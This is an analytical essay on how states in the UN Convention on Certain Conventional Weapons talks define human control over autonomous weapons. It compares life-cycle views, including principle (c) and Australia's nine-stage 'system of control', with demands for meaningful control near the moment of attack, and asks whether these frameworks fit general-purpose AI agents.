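# Life-cycle and system-of-control accounts of human control over weapons, and whether they fit general-purpose AI agents

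## Human control over weapons as a question for states

In diplomacy, human control over weapons is the question of what people must decide, understand and be able to stop when a machine applies force. Governments have discussed it formally since 2014, as weapons that find and strike targets without a person approving each strike came closer to ordinary use. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found broad agreement that some level of control must remain however autonomous the weapon is. But governments disagree about where that control lies. Some locate it in a person's decision about a particular attack, and others in everything people do with a weapon, from its design to the inquiry after its use.

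### The convention and its consensus rule

The main forum for this argument is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 and now has 128 parties. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) describes it as a framework treaty. It rests on two general rules of the law of war, one against indiscriminate attacks and one against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Its protocols apply those rules to particular weapons, such as mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and blinding lasers. Many governments want a further protocol on autonomous weapons. The convention covers only armed conflict, so it would not cover a police force that bought such a weapon.

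In 2013, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, the parties called a meeting of experts on the subject. After three meetings they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Any party may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. The GGE does not make law but reports to the parties, who decide what to do with the report.

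The states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so in practice a text passes only if no government objects. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works the same way. According to Digital Watch's overview, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delegations ended the 2020 round without an agreed report, and in 2021 they could not agree on how to reflect their deliberations. In both years the chair issued a summary instead, which commits no state.

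When delegations agree, they often do so by choosing wording that leaves their dispute unresolved. Since 2023 the GGE's task has been to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which allows one government to prepare a treaty and another a list of voluntary practices. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 refused the verb "negotiate" in the next mandate, and the parties settled on "develop". A few determined delegations can also get text removed at the end of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to design and development among the passages removed from the GGE's final report in September 2026, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

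A sentence in a GGE report is therefore poor evidence of what most governments want. It shows only that no government blocked it, and a large majority may have supported a sentence that was left out. Around 100 countries backed legally binding rules in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, but the agreed mandate leaves open whether any rules will be legally binding.

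### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The GGE's subject is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's evolving draft, characterises such a system as one or more weapons joined with "technological components" so that, without a human operator stepping in, the whole can identify a target, select it and engage it (apply force to it).

A remotely piloted drone falls outside this definition if its pilot picks the target, even if sophisticated software keeps it in the air. A loitering munition falls inside it if an officer has programmed it to look for tanks of a certain shape within a certain square and it then finds one and dives. Under the draft, the officer's choice of parameters does not exclude the weapon. The definition also does not require artificial intelligence. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026),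 the practical consequence is that the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

Delegations disputed almost every word of this characterisation. An earlier draft from the chair had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the addition of "identify" as one of the most debated issues of that session. Each function added to the list gives a government one more way to argue that its own weapon does not qualify. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its designers' purpose.

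### Three rules for an attack, and a review before it

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how people fight armed conflicts. It places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines. Three of its rules apply to every attack.

Suppose a lorry loaded with ammunition stops beside a village market, and a commander wants to destroy it. The rule of distinction lets her attack the lorry, which is a military objective, but forbids her to aim at the traders or their stalls. The rule of proportionality forbids the attack altogether if she expects civilian deaths and damage that would be excessive compared with the military advantage she anticipates. No formula settles that comparison, but destroying a lorry that is carrying shells to a battle that evening brings more military advantage than destroying one that is carrying spare boots. The rule of precautions obliges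 her to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking that the lorry still holds ammunition, choosing a smaller bomb, waiting until the market closes, or calling off the strike if a school bus pulls up.

All of these answers can change within an hour, which is a problem for autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes respect for IHL, gives the example of a civilian bus in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The bus is a lawful target while troops use it, but then it goes back to carrying passengers, and a weapon set to strike it may arrive after the change. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars, because these are far less likely to become civilian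 between launch and strike.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers conduct this review long before a commander considers a target, and no international body checks their work. They examine the weapon and its expected uses, but they cannot determine in advance whether a particular strike beside a market will be proportionate.

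The duty also has gaps. Turkey has not joined the Protocol, and its delegate told the GGE in September 2026 that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. The 2025 draft would have states review a weapon again after any modification that significantly changes how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. That provision matters much more for a weapon whose makers keep changing its software than for a rifle.

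### Where control is supposed to sit

The stricter standard is called meaningful human control. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the review clause, and Puscas attributes its influence to its focus on human control over the critical decisions in the use of lethal force. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out token participation, such as that of an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) lists users' functional understanding of the system as a key component, and adds that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful human control.

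Campaigners also want human control to do more than ensure lawful results. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that states risked playing down the broader importance of human control over force as the talks concentrated on compliance with international law. On this view, it is wrong for a machine to decide which person dies, even if a careful officer would have chosen the same one. The coalition therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

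The United States has criticized this family of phrases as vague. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records its delegation as saying that "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the wording then in the draft, was a new term that IHL does not require. The delegation said that states interpret such terms differently, and it wanted the GGE to spell out existing legal duties and the measures that help people carry them out. The complaint has some force, since Puscas, who is not hostile to the idea, also finds that its theoretical, practical and legal ambiguities were never resolved. But leaving the matter to each state also has a drawback. Russia holds that human control is important and that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Austria replied at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that a myriad of national approaches could undermine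 the law, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

On the second view, humans exercise control across the weapon's life cycle. The first consensus language for this view appears in the GGE's 2019 guiding principles, one of which allows for human-machine interaction at various stages of the life cycle. A document from the GGE's 2020 session, quoted by Puscas, goes further, stating that effective human control need not mean direct, manual control and can consist of limits on the weapon and on the environment where it is used. Turkey took the same position in 2026, saying that references to control should not require constant direct human control at every phase.

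The case for this view is largely practical. An operator with ten seconds to decide and a screen full of symbols may contribute very little, whereas an engineer with a year can prevent the weapon from leaving a given area or firing at anything slower than a missile. The objection to it concerns responsibility. If forty people each controlled a small part of the process and the weapon bombed a market, investigators may find that each of them did their job properly and that nobody judged the attack itself.

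The camps agree on more than their slogans suggest, and hardly anyone denies that design and testing matter. The ICRC, which presses for binding limits, calls the draft's life-cycle duties on testing and predictability essential to making human control meaningful. Its 2020 joint report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposed three practical kinds of control: over the weapon's parameters, over the environment of use, and through human supervision during use. The first is largely the work of designers. The dispute is over whether enough work beforehand can make up for the absence of a person who knows the facts of a particular attack and decides on it. That is partly an empirical question about how well people can foresee the conditions a weapon will meet, but it is also a moral question that test data cannot settle.

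### A ship's gun in automatic mode

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, used as the last defence against incoming missiles. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and is detected six kilometres away will arrive in 20 seconds. An operator who had to notice it, think and approve the shot would use up much of that time, so the crew can switch the gun to automatic. Its computer then compares each object on the radar with stored settings, such as those for speed, course and distance, fires at whatever matches, and stops when the object breaks up or turns away.

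The gun identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention, and on the chair's reading its defensive purpose makes no difference. It therefore seems to be a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), although the 2025 draft left open whether certain types of system might be excluded.

Someone who locates control in the decision about an attack will look at the officer who switched the gun to automatic. She knew which waters the ship was in, that no airliner was near, and what the gun would fire at, and she could turn it off. She did not pick this missile as the target, but her decision covered a few kilometres of sea for about an hour, and the gun was unlikely to meet anything else there that matched its settings in that time. Most advocates of meaningful human control could probably accept that.

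On the life-cycle reading, her order is one part of human control among many. Engineers chose the speed below which the gun does not fire. A trials team shot at target drones in rain and heavy seas, lawyers reviewed the results, and staff officers wrote the rules on when a captain may use automatic mode. Instructors trained the crew. After a bad shot, investigators would study the recordings and send changes to the engineers.

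The two readings agree at sea, which helps explain why guns of this kind caused so little alarm. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns that states are loosening those constraints.

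If the same gun sits on a trailer guarding a power station near a city airport, the officer can no longer assume that only missiles will cross its path. On the first reading she has lost control, whatever happened in the factory. On the second, the sea trials and the legal review do not cover the new use, and people must do them again. Both readings rule out the deployment for now. They differ if the manufacturer then runs new trials over land and the gun tells airliners from missiles with very few errors, by a method the crew do not understand. A supporter of the life-cycle view can say that people control this gun because they tested, limited and approved it. A campaigner for meaningful human control would answer that the people who switch it on do not know what will follow.

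### General-purpose agents

A general-purpose agent is built on a general-purpose language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and then taught to follow instructions. The agent plans and takes actions with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs computer code, and it is not designed for one fixed task. Civilian firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these systems and sell them to students, insurers and ministries. For the ship's gun, a navy specified what the gun had to hit, at what range and how reliably, and the maker, the testers and the lawyers all worked from that document. An agent has no such specification. A user gives it a task by typing it in, and the firm may replace the underlying model within months. Whether an agent is part of a weapon depends on what people connect it to. An agent whose output fires a launcher could be one of the "technological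 components" in the GGE's characterisation. An agent that proposes targets to an officer who decides is a decision-support system, and Puscas does not count such an arrangement as autonomous in itself. By Digital Watch's account, the GGE's first report, in 2017, concluded that its work should not hamper civilian research on these technologies.

### The texts

- 2018–2019: the GGE's guiding principles, including principle (c) on human-machine interaction.
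- 2019: Australia's account of its "system of control", the layered legal, technical and command measures that together govern its use of force.
- 2018–2026: the United Kingdom's statements on context-appropriate human involvement, under which the human role varies with the system and its use.
- 2023: the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and which other states may endorse.
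- September 2026: the elements of an instrument on LAWS that the GGE adopted by consensus in Geneva.

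## The guiding principle on human-machine interaction, 2018–2019

The GGE met for ten days in 2018 under an Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, and at the end of August it agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles, which are listed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Most restate points that few delegations disputed, such as that IHL applies to these weapons, that states must determine whether a new weapon would break international law, and that risk assessment belongs in design and testing. Delegations also agreed that their talks should not hamper civilian uses of the technology.

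Principle (b) came closest to addressing human control. Under it, people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and states should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle. But none of the ten principles described what people have to do with a weapon. The GGE instead recommended further talks on the "extent and quality" of human-machine interaction in the various phases of a weapon's life.

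### Six points of contact

Gill had prepared a diagram for this discussion, the "sunrise slide". It showed the points at which people deal with a weapon, which the GGE called touchpoints. At first there were four: research and development, testing, deployment, and use. Some delegations wanted to add the political decisions that come before development and the assessment that follows use, and others raised the place of training. The GGE's agreed conclusions include all of these, and number the stages from zero to five. For a loitering munition that hunts tanks, they might look like this:

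- Stage 0, political direction before development: a government decides whether it wants such a weapon and what rules will govern the programme.
- Stage 1, research and development: engineers choose the sensors, collect images of tanks and decide what the operator will see on the screen.
- Stage 2, testing, evaluation and certification: a trials team checks how often the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank, and officials certify it for certain conditions.
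- Stage 3, deployment, training, command and control: instructors train the crews, and commanders decide which units may launch it and where.
- Stage 4, use and abort: an officer sets the search area and launches, and calls the munition back if she can.
- Stage 5, assessment after use: investigators study what it hit.

A solid line on the diagram showed how far regulation could extend. National rules could cover every stage, while international or industry rules might cover fewer.

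The diagram names stages without setting a standard for any of them. Delegations suggested some standards in the discussion, and a few were demanding. They proposed that engineers should build the weapon so that an operator can really control it, that people should take the concrete decisions about when and where to use force, and that the weapon should have a communication link, even an intermittent one, with the chain of command. Requiring a link would exclude a munition that searches for three days in radio silence. These proposals appear in the chair's summary, however, which Gill annexed on his own responsibility. Under the weaker text that the GGE agreed, human responsibility for the use of force "could extend to intervention" in a weapon's operation, to the extent possible or feasible, if that is necessary to comply with IHL.

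### How the eleventh principle lost the word "control"

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the GGE in 2019. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the GGE recommended that the parties drop the qualifier "possible" and adopt all ten principles, plus a new one. The GGE inserted the new principle as (c), so the old (c), on accountability, became (d). The CCW's parties adopted the list that November and annexed it to the United Nations' *Final report* (2019) of their meeting.

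Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin connect the addition to delegations' growing attention to human control, but it does not contain the words "human control". Most delegations preferred that term, while Australia and the United States in particular objected that people could interpret "control" in different and even contradictory ways. The United States wanted "human judgement" instead, and at its insistence the GGE removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its whole 2019 report.

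Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, reports that on the last night of those talks, which ended at 3:08 a.m., France, Russia and the United Kingdom also spoke against any reference to human control, and that the objectors specifically did not want it in the new principle. Acheson works for Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for a ban, and attributes the objections to these governments' weapons programmes. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin instead place the United Kingdom among several states that offered alternative terms as a compromise. French policy was not hostile to the idea of human control. Earlier that year the French armed forces minister had said that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that escaped "any form of human control". In Geneva, France rejected the term's use in an agreed text, where other states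 could later hold France to a meaning it had not chosen.

### Reading principle (c)

Under principle (c), human-machine interaction "may take various forms" and may happen at "various stages of the life cycle", and it "should ensure" that the potential use of these weapons complies with applicable international law, in particular IHL. Decisions about the "quality and extent" of this interaction should consider a range of factors, such as the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon system as a whole.

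The term "human-machine interaction" does not specify how much authority the person has. It covers both an officer who refuses a proposed strike and a technician who dismisses a warning on a screen. "Control" would at least have implied that the person could change what happened.

The phrase "various forms" in the guiding principle is compatible with every combination of the terms Gill listed in 2018. He listed eight nouns that delegations were using after the word "human", from participation and involvement to control, judgement and decision, and adjectives to put before it, among them "meaningful", "sufficient" and "minimum level of". A state that signs up to "various forms" has therefore not chosen between supervising a weapon and merely having validated it.

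Principle (c) says that human-machine interaction "may" be implemented at "various stages of the life cycle", which permits interaction at those stages but does not require it. Gill's diagram had six named stages, but principle (c) names none, and a state need not show interaction at any particular one. Supporters of the principle can reasonably say that this matches reality, since a naval mine and a guided missile call for human work at different moments. The wording also lets a state have almost all of the interaction take place in the factory and very little during the attack.

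The phrase "should ensure" joins a weak auxiliary to a strong verb. The neighbouring principles on responsibility, accountability and legal review all use "must", so the GGE could have used it here too. "Ensure", though, sets a result. A ministry that holds a meeting about a weapon has not met the standard if the meeting made no difference to whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully. In *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), written for the campaign group Article 36, Richard Moyes considers this link between interaction and legal compliance useful. But the law in question already binds the state, so a government that believed its weapons were lawful could accept the principle without changing any of its procedures.

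The principle covers the "potential use" of weapons based on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS, but delegations had not agreed what those were. Some had told the GGE in 2018 that existing weapons were not its subject, while others thought that LAWS already existed. A government in the first group could affirm principle (c) and hold that it applied to nothing in its arsenal. A more generous reading is that "potential" places part of the test before a weapon is first fired, because somebody has to judge its foreseeable uses.

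Principle (c) addresses the "quality and extent" of human-machine interaction, a question the GGE had left open the year before. It lists factors to consider but does not indicate whether each calls for more or less human interaction. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), submitted during the final two days of the talks, argues that the more complex the environment and the task, the greater the need for direct human control. Principle (c) is consistent with that, but a state could equally argue that a complex battlefield calls for less human interaction, because people react too slowly there.

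Moyes finds one implied limit in this sentence. If people must take the operational context into account, at least some interaction should happen when they can know that context. That would rule out a weapon whose last human involvement came before anyone knew where it would be used. But he notes that a state could easily avoid this limit, because "operational context" could mean a specific operation next Tuesday or only that the system will be used at sea. He calls the principle a useful addition, "but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

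### Beside the principle on responsibility

Principles (b) and (c) both refer to the life cycle, and governments that favour a spread of measures often rely on both. Principle (b) uses "must" and "entire life cycle", but it concerns responsibility, meaning who answers for a decision. Principle (c) covers what people do with the machine, but uses only "may" and "various stages". Together, the principles require a state to keep somebody answerable throughout the life cycle but let human contact with the weapon be limited to some stages.

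Principle (b) is also narrower than its reference to the life cycle suggests, because it concerns responsibility for "decisions on the use of weapons systems", which programmers seldom make. The life-cycle wording could mean that everyone from the programmer onwards shares responsibility for the weapon's use, or that earlier work must leave the person who decides on use able to answer for it. The text does not settle which reading is correct, and the two have very different consequences for a state that wants to spread control widely.

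Moyes thinks the reference to the life cycle adds little, because it does not address how autonomy can separate responsibility from accountability. Suppose a ministry authorises a munition to search a whole province for a week, and a colonel launches it under those rules. On the fourth day it hits a column of farm vehicles. The colonel is accountable, since she gave the order within a chain of command. But she could not have known what would be on that road, so it seems unreasonable to hold her responsible in any fuller sense. The chain of command in principle (d) and the formal responsibility in principle (b) are both intact.

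Moyes accepts that such a gap would result from poor human management, in this case by an institution that allowed the weapon too much scope. He worries that armed forces will get used to it, and that responsibility and accountability will spread through the organisation until "neither really fall anywhere at all". He names working papers by the United Kingdom and Australia as steps in that direction, and says they offer bureaucratic mechanisms that are all presented as working but do not answer the central questions.

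Gill's summary records the answer that supporters of distributed control gave in 2018. Some delegations argued that no single touchpoint could describe the whole human role, and warned against looking for a "silver bullet" such as the human in the loop. They held that distributing control across touchpoints did not dilute responsibility, because accountability ran through all of them. This is a claim about how organisations ought to work, and it holds if each person's duties are defined and somebody checks that the combined result is a lawful attack. It fails in the case of the colonel and the farm vehicles, where every stage had an accountable person but none of them had judged the risk to that road.

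### How close to the attack

The other main objection was that human judgement has to be close in time to an attack. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), which gives Gjorgjinski's view of the talks, records this argument twice, saying that judgement has to be close in time to be "meaningful or appropriate" and reasonably close "to remain valid". Gjorgjinski does not say which delegations made the argument, or how many, and he places it among the points on which the GGE had not reached consensus.

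This is because the facts needed to judge distinction and proportionality can change within hours, as in the ICRC's example of the bus. Work at earlier stages can reduce the number of facts that matter, but it cannot supply those facts.

Estonia and Finland had also focused on this end of the process. Amoroso and Tamburrini, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, quote the two countries' phrase about "the final interaction" between a human and a weapon system before it delivers force. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they argue that the most crucial issue for human control is which decisions belong exclusively to people at that point. They criticise what they call the Dutch approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. This approach may work for a bridge that planners have identified in advance, but it helps little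 with targets of opportunity, which nobody knew about at the planning stage, and it is especially troubling where civilians are present.

In its statement to the GGE, Estonia (2019) argued that human control is a practical means of complying with the law and does not arise from any discrete rule. People must exercise as much control as is necessary for the weapon to operate consistently with the law. They do this through a series of interactions, and the combination must amount to the necessary control, "rather than any of them considered in isolation". Estonia offered Australia's system of control as a helpful example. It also kept a firm duty for commanders and operators at the end of the chain, who may rely on an autonomous function only if they are confident that it will not lead to breaches of the law in the situation at the time. Principle (c) permits this combination of a series of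 measures and a check on current facts, but does not require it.

States that resisted a rule about the final moment had a good practical argument too. Some pointed out to the GGE in 2019 that many weapons already in service do not allow supervision while they operate, and others that there is always a point after which nobody can intervene. In 2018, one delegation had described an example, an anti-tank artillery system whose warhead releases two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that scan an area 200 metres across. If the sensors find a target, the munition strikes it, and otherwise it destroys itself. The crew choose the target area but cannot intervene after the release. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states, and the presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead.

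The artillery system is a hard case for anyone who wants a person to be able to stop the weapon. The ICRC's paper treats supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate as absolute minimum requirements, though it warns that they are not a complete solution, because operators trust machines too readily or lose track of events. The artillery system does not seem to meet that minimum. It also appears to belong on the lowest of Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels of human control, where a program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement, which they regard as incompatible with meaningful human control. Either two governments' lawyers approved a weapon they should have rejected, or the minimum is too strict for munitions that search a small area very briefly.

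The argument about time handles this case better. The crew pick an area and fire, and the munitions arrive soon afterwards, so the facts behind the decision are still current. If the same sensors were on a drone that circled the same valley for three days, the engineers, testers, lawyers, instructors and officers would have done the same work and the crew would still choose the area, but the commander's knowledge would be older when the weapon struck. An opponent who insists on judgement close to the attack can explain why the drone is worse than the shell. A state that relies on principle (c) can also explain it, since the operational context has changed, but only if the state chooses to give that factor weight.

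### Whether a state can fail it

Critics of principle (c) suspect that any government can meet it by having a committee involved at some point in procurement. The clause on forms and stages is that weak. People design every weapon, so every weapon involves some human interaction at some stage, and every state meets the clause.

The words "should ensure" require more than having some procedure. A state might test an autonomous weapon in an empty desert, review it, train its crews and then use it in a city, where it hits ambulances. That state had procedures at nearly every stage, but on the plain words of the principle it has failed, because the interaction did not ensure lawful use. A state also fails if it applies one checklist to every weapon and every theatre, because it has not considered the operational context.

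Either failure would be hard to prove. In the case of the ambulances, the state would already face an accusation under IHL, and principle (c) would add nothing to it. The principle could have mattered earlier, when the crews had the weapon and the human role was too limited, before anyone had been hurt, but it sets no threshold for judging that role. Governments also judge their own procedures, and outsiders see little of them. In 2018, delegations observed that the quality of legal reviews was difficult to assess because states make only a limited number public. A government asked about its use of the weapon in the city could reply that it had considered the context and found its arrangements sufficient.

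The status of the list makes a finding of failure even less likely. The GGE affirmed its principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and Moyes emphasises that they are guidance for the GGE's further work and were never meant as its product. France and Germany soon presented them as something more by including them in a political declaration by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a grouping of states. Moyes says this allowed the two to claim that they had kept their promise to work for such a declaration. In the CCW, the principles remained an input to further work. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 8* (2019) records that the parties gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2020 to consider them along with its earlier conclusions and further legal, technological and military work.

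Gjorgjinski's summary sets out the choice that those meetings would have had to make. States could require direct human control and list exceptions, or they could require meaningful human control, or control with some other adjective, and prohibit specific things. Either approach would have given principle (c) a minimum standard that a state could clearly fail to meet. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that in 2019 delegations could not agree on the type or degree of control for the different stages, and the ICRC was still urging them to agree the day before the talks closed.

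## Australia's system of control, 2019

In March 2019, five months before the GGE agreed on principle (c), Australia gave it a paper titled *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2019). The paper describes in detail how Australia's armed forces apply human control throughout a weapon's life, in nine stages that run from the law that binds a government to the inquiry after an attack. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that the delegation presented a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls in design, development, training and use.

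In its November 2018 statement, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva asked for talks that paid more attention to the realities of conflict, including how modern militaries exercise human control, and called a ban on LAWS premature. Australia also submitted a paper that year on legal reviews of new weapons. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) quotes an Australian Defence Force (ADF) document that describes both this paper and the 2019 one as an attempt to demonstrate that existing IHL is enough to regulate current and envisaged weapons. The 2019 paper therefore describes how a military works and also supports a case against new law, though the description could be accurate even if the case is wrong.

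### From the rifle to the drone

Many people besides the soldier who fires a rifle help control it, according to Sanders (2024) in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*. A government directed the army to buy the rifle, testers assessed whether it performed as expected, and lawyers confirmed that this performance met legal standards. An instructor taught the soldier the rifle's limitations, and commanders restricted when and how he may fire it. Sanders, a former legal officer in the Australian Army, wrote this assessment of the Australian approach for the international law blog Opinio Juris.

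Australia's argument also starts from the view that armed forces have never relied only on the person at the trigger to control weapons. On this view, when a machine takes over the aiming, engineers, testers and commanders do more of what the soldier used to do, so control shifts to the stages they handle. A state that already controls weapons this way can extend its system to autonomous weapons. In 2019 the government concluded that no specific ban was necessary for the time being if states upheld their existing legal obligations.

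### The nine stages

Devitt and Copeland list the stages under Australia's names for them. To illustrate what each stage might involve, suppose the Australian Army buys a drone that circles an area for two hours, listens for the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles, and dives on any it finds. Airports, ships and weather services also use radar, so the main danger is that the drone mistakes one of their radars for the enemy's.

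1. Legal and Policy Framework. Ministers and parliament decide what kinds of weapon the army may own and which treaties bind it. They leave behind statutes, white papers and strategic reviews. If these do not address which legal judgements a machine may make, every later team has to guess.
2. Design and Development. Engineers, often at a private company, choose which radar signals the drone will treat as hostile and whether a crew can call it back. Their record is the specification and the software. An engineer who puts a weather radar on the hostile list has built a drone that attacks weather stations.
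3. Testing, Evaluation and Review. A trials team flies the drone against various transmitters and counts its mistakes, and lawyers decide whether the army can use it lawfully. They produce a test report and a legal opinion. If nobody switches on a weather radar during the trials, the report will contain no errors of that kind.
4. Acceptance, Training and Certification. Senior officials take the drone into service, perhaps on conditions, and instructors qualify the first crews. An acceptance certificate and training records remain. Crews who come away thinking that the drone recognises enemy radars, when it only compares signals with a list, will trust it too much.
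5. Pre-deployment Selection. Planners choose this drone for a particular operation over, say, an aircraft with a pilot, and the plan records the choice. A poor choice might send a drone that engineers built for open desert to a busy coast.
6. Weapon Use Parameters. Staff officers limit the area, the flying time and the types of radar. The order and the drone's settings show what they decided. A search area that is ten kilometres too wide may include an airport.
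7. Pre-deployment Certification and Training. Commanders confirm that these crews can operate the drone within these limits, and sign a certificate. If the crews trained on older software, they may not know that the drone now stays in the air for longer.
8. Strategic and Military Controls for the Use of Force. The government and senior commanders issue rules of engagement, the standing orders on when forces may fire, along with directives on targets. An officer launches the drone under those orders, and a log records it. If her decision is wrong, the drone may carry out an unlawful attack, and nobody can prevent it unless the crew can still call the drone back.
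9. After-Action Evaluation. Investigators compare what the drone hit with what the commander wanted it to hit, and report to everyone who worked on the earlier stages. Without that report the same mistake is likely to happen again.

Seven of the nine stages come before the force deploys. No stage name refers to the individual attack, whereas Gill's 2018 diagram had a stage called "use and abort". An officer's decision to launch falls under the general heading of controls for the use of force, along with orders that a minister may have approved months earlier.

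Sanders describes after-action evaluation as a feedback loop that connects all the stages. The loop works less well for this drone than for a rifle, because the drone destroys itself when it strikes. A radar that stops transmitting also looks the same from a distance whether it belonged to a missile battery or a weather service. Devitt and Copeland add a more general problem, that people may never examine the reasons behind a decision that turned out as they expected.

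### A strike that nobody approves individually

Sanders explains that, under Australia's system, the law does not necessarily require direct human control at the point where a weapon takes effect. With suitable design choices and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without any human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

Proportionality is the hardest part of the law to fit into this scheme, because whether an attack is proportionate can change after the launch. Sanders proposes that engineers or commanders set a control beforehand that stops the weapon from striking when it cannot adequately assess the military advantage and the harm to civilians. For the drone, a commander might judge that any air-defence radar in a certain stretch of empty desert will be worth destroying during the next two hours. The software would then block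 attacks anywhere else or at any other time. The commander judges all the permitted attacks together in advance, so nobody weighs each one separately.

This is close to what commanders do when they order artillery fire on an area, and it is reasonable as long as circumstances don't change. But the limits would stay the same even if the enemy surrendered in the first hour or moved a radar into a village inside the search area. Some states raised this timing problem with the GGE in 2019. Australia's system allows remedies, such as a shorter flight or a radio link to recall the drone, but none of its listed stages requires one.

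### Whether the stages add up

Several layers of control can be safer than one, but they add less safety when they rely on the same information. Suppose the drone's hostile list wrongly includes a common weather radar, and the trials team, the lawyers and the instructors each have a 90 per cent chance of noticing. If they check independently, all three will miss the error only once in a thousand times. But Sanders notes that the people who review an autonomous weapon judge it on test data and information from its developers, and instructors would probably teach from the same documents. If the trials team misses the radar, the others have little chance of finding it, and the chance that everyone misses it rises to nearly one in ten.

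The stages also serve different purposes, so good work at one may not help at another. Even excellent trials of a drone that has never misidentified a radar cannot prevent a commander from unlawfully sending it to destroy the civilian radar at an airport.

Strong early work can make up for weak later work by leaving less to decide. If engineers build the drone so that it cannot leave the desert, a tired crew can do less harm with it, as long as the engineers correctly foresaw what would be in the desert. A careful commander can also make up for weak early work by refusing to launch a faulty drone, but only if the testers have told her about the fault. A soldier can see for himself that his rifle shoots to the left, but the drone's commander has to rely on other people's reports.

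The claim that autonomy moves control without removing it is therefore only partly right. Engineers can take over a soldier's aim, and probably improve on it, but they cannot know in advance that a school bus will stop beside the target. A commander who watches the area and can call the weapon back can still respond to the bus. If nobody can do that, this part of human control is gone, however thorough the earlier stages were.

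Australia had another reason for confidence, having said in 2018 that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility. If so, armed forces have their own reasons to keep their weapons under control. Commanders do avoid weapons that might turn on their own troops, but a weapon can be useful to an army and still be unpredictable for nearby civilians. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades without knowing who would step on them, because the mines still kept the enemy out of a field.

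### Who checks the whole

Nobody at any of the nine stages has the job of judging whether the combination of controls is good enough. The legal review comes nearest, but the lawyers may finish it years before planners choose an operation and staff officers draw the search area. Investigators in the last stage can see the whole chain, but only after the attack.

Like Moyes, Sanders warns that such a system can diffuse accountability, with each participant assuming that legal compliance is "someone else's problem". Devitt and Copeland mention the opposite danger, in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a much larger system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". After the drone hits a weather station, for example, an inquiry might punish the lieutenant who launched it, because her name is in the log.

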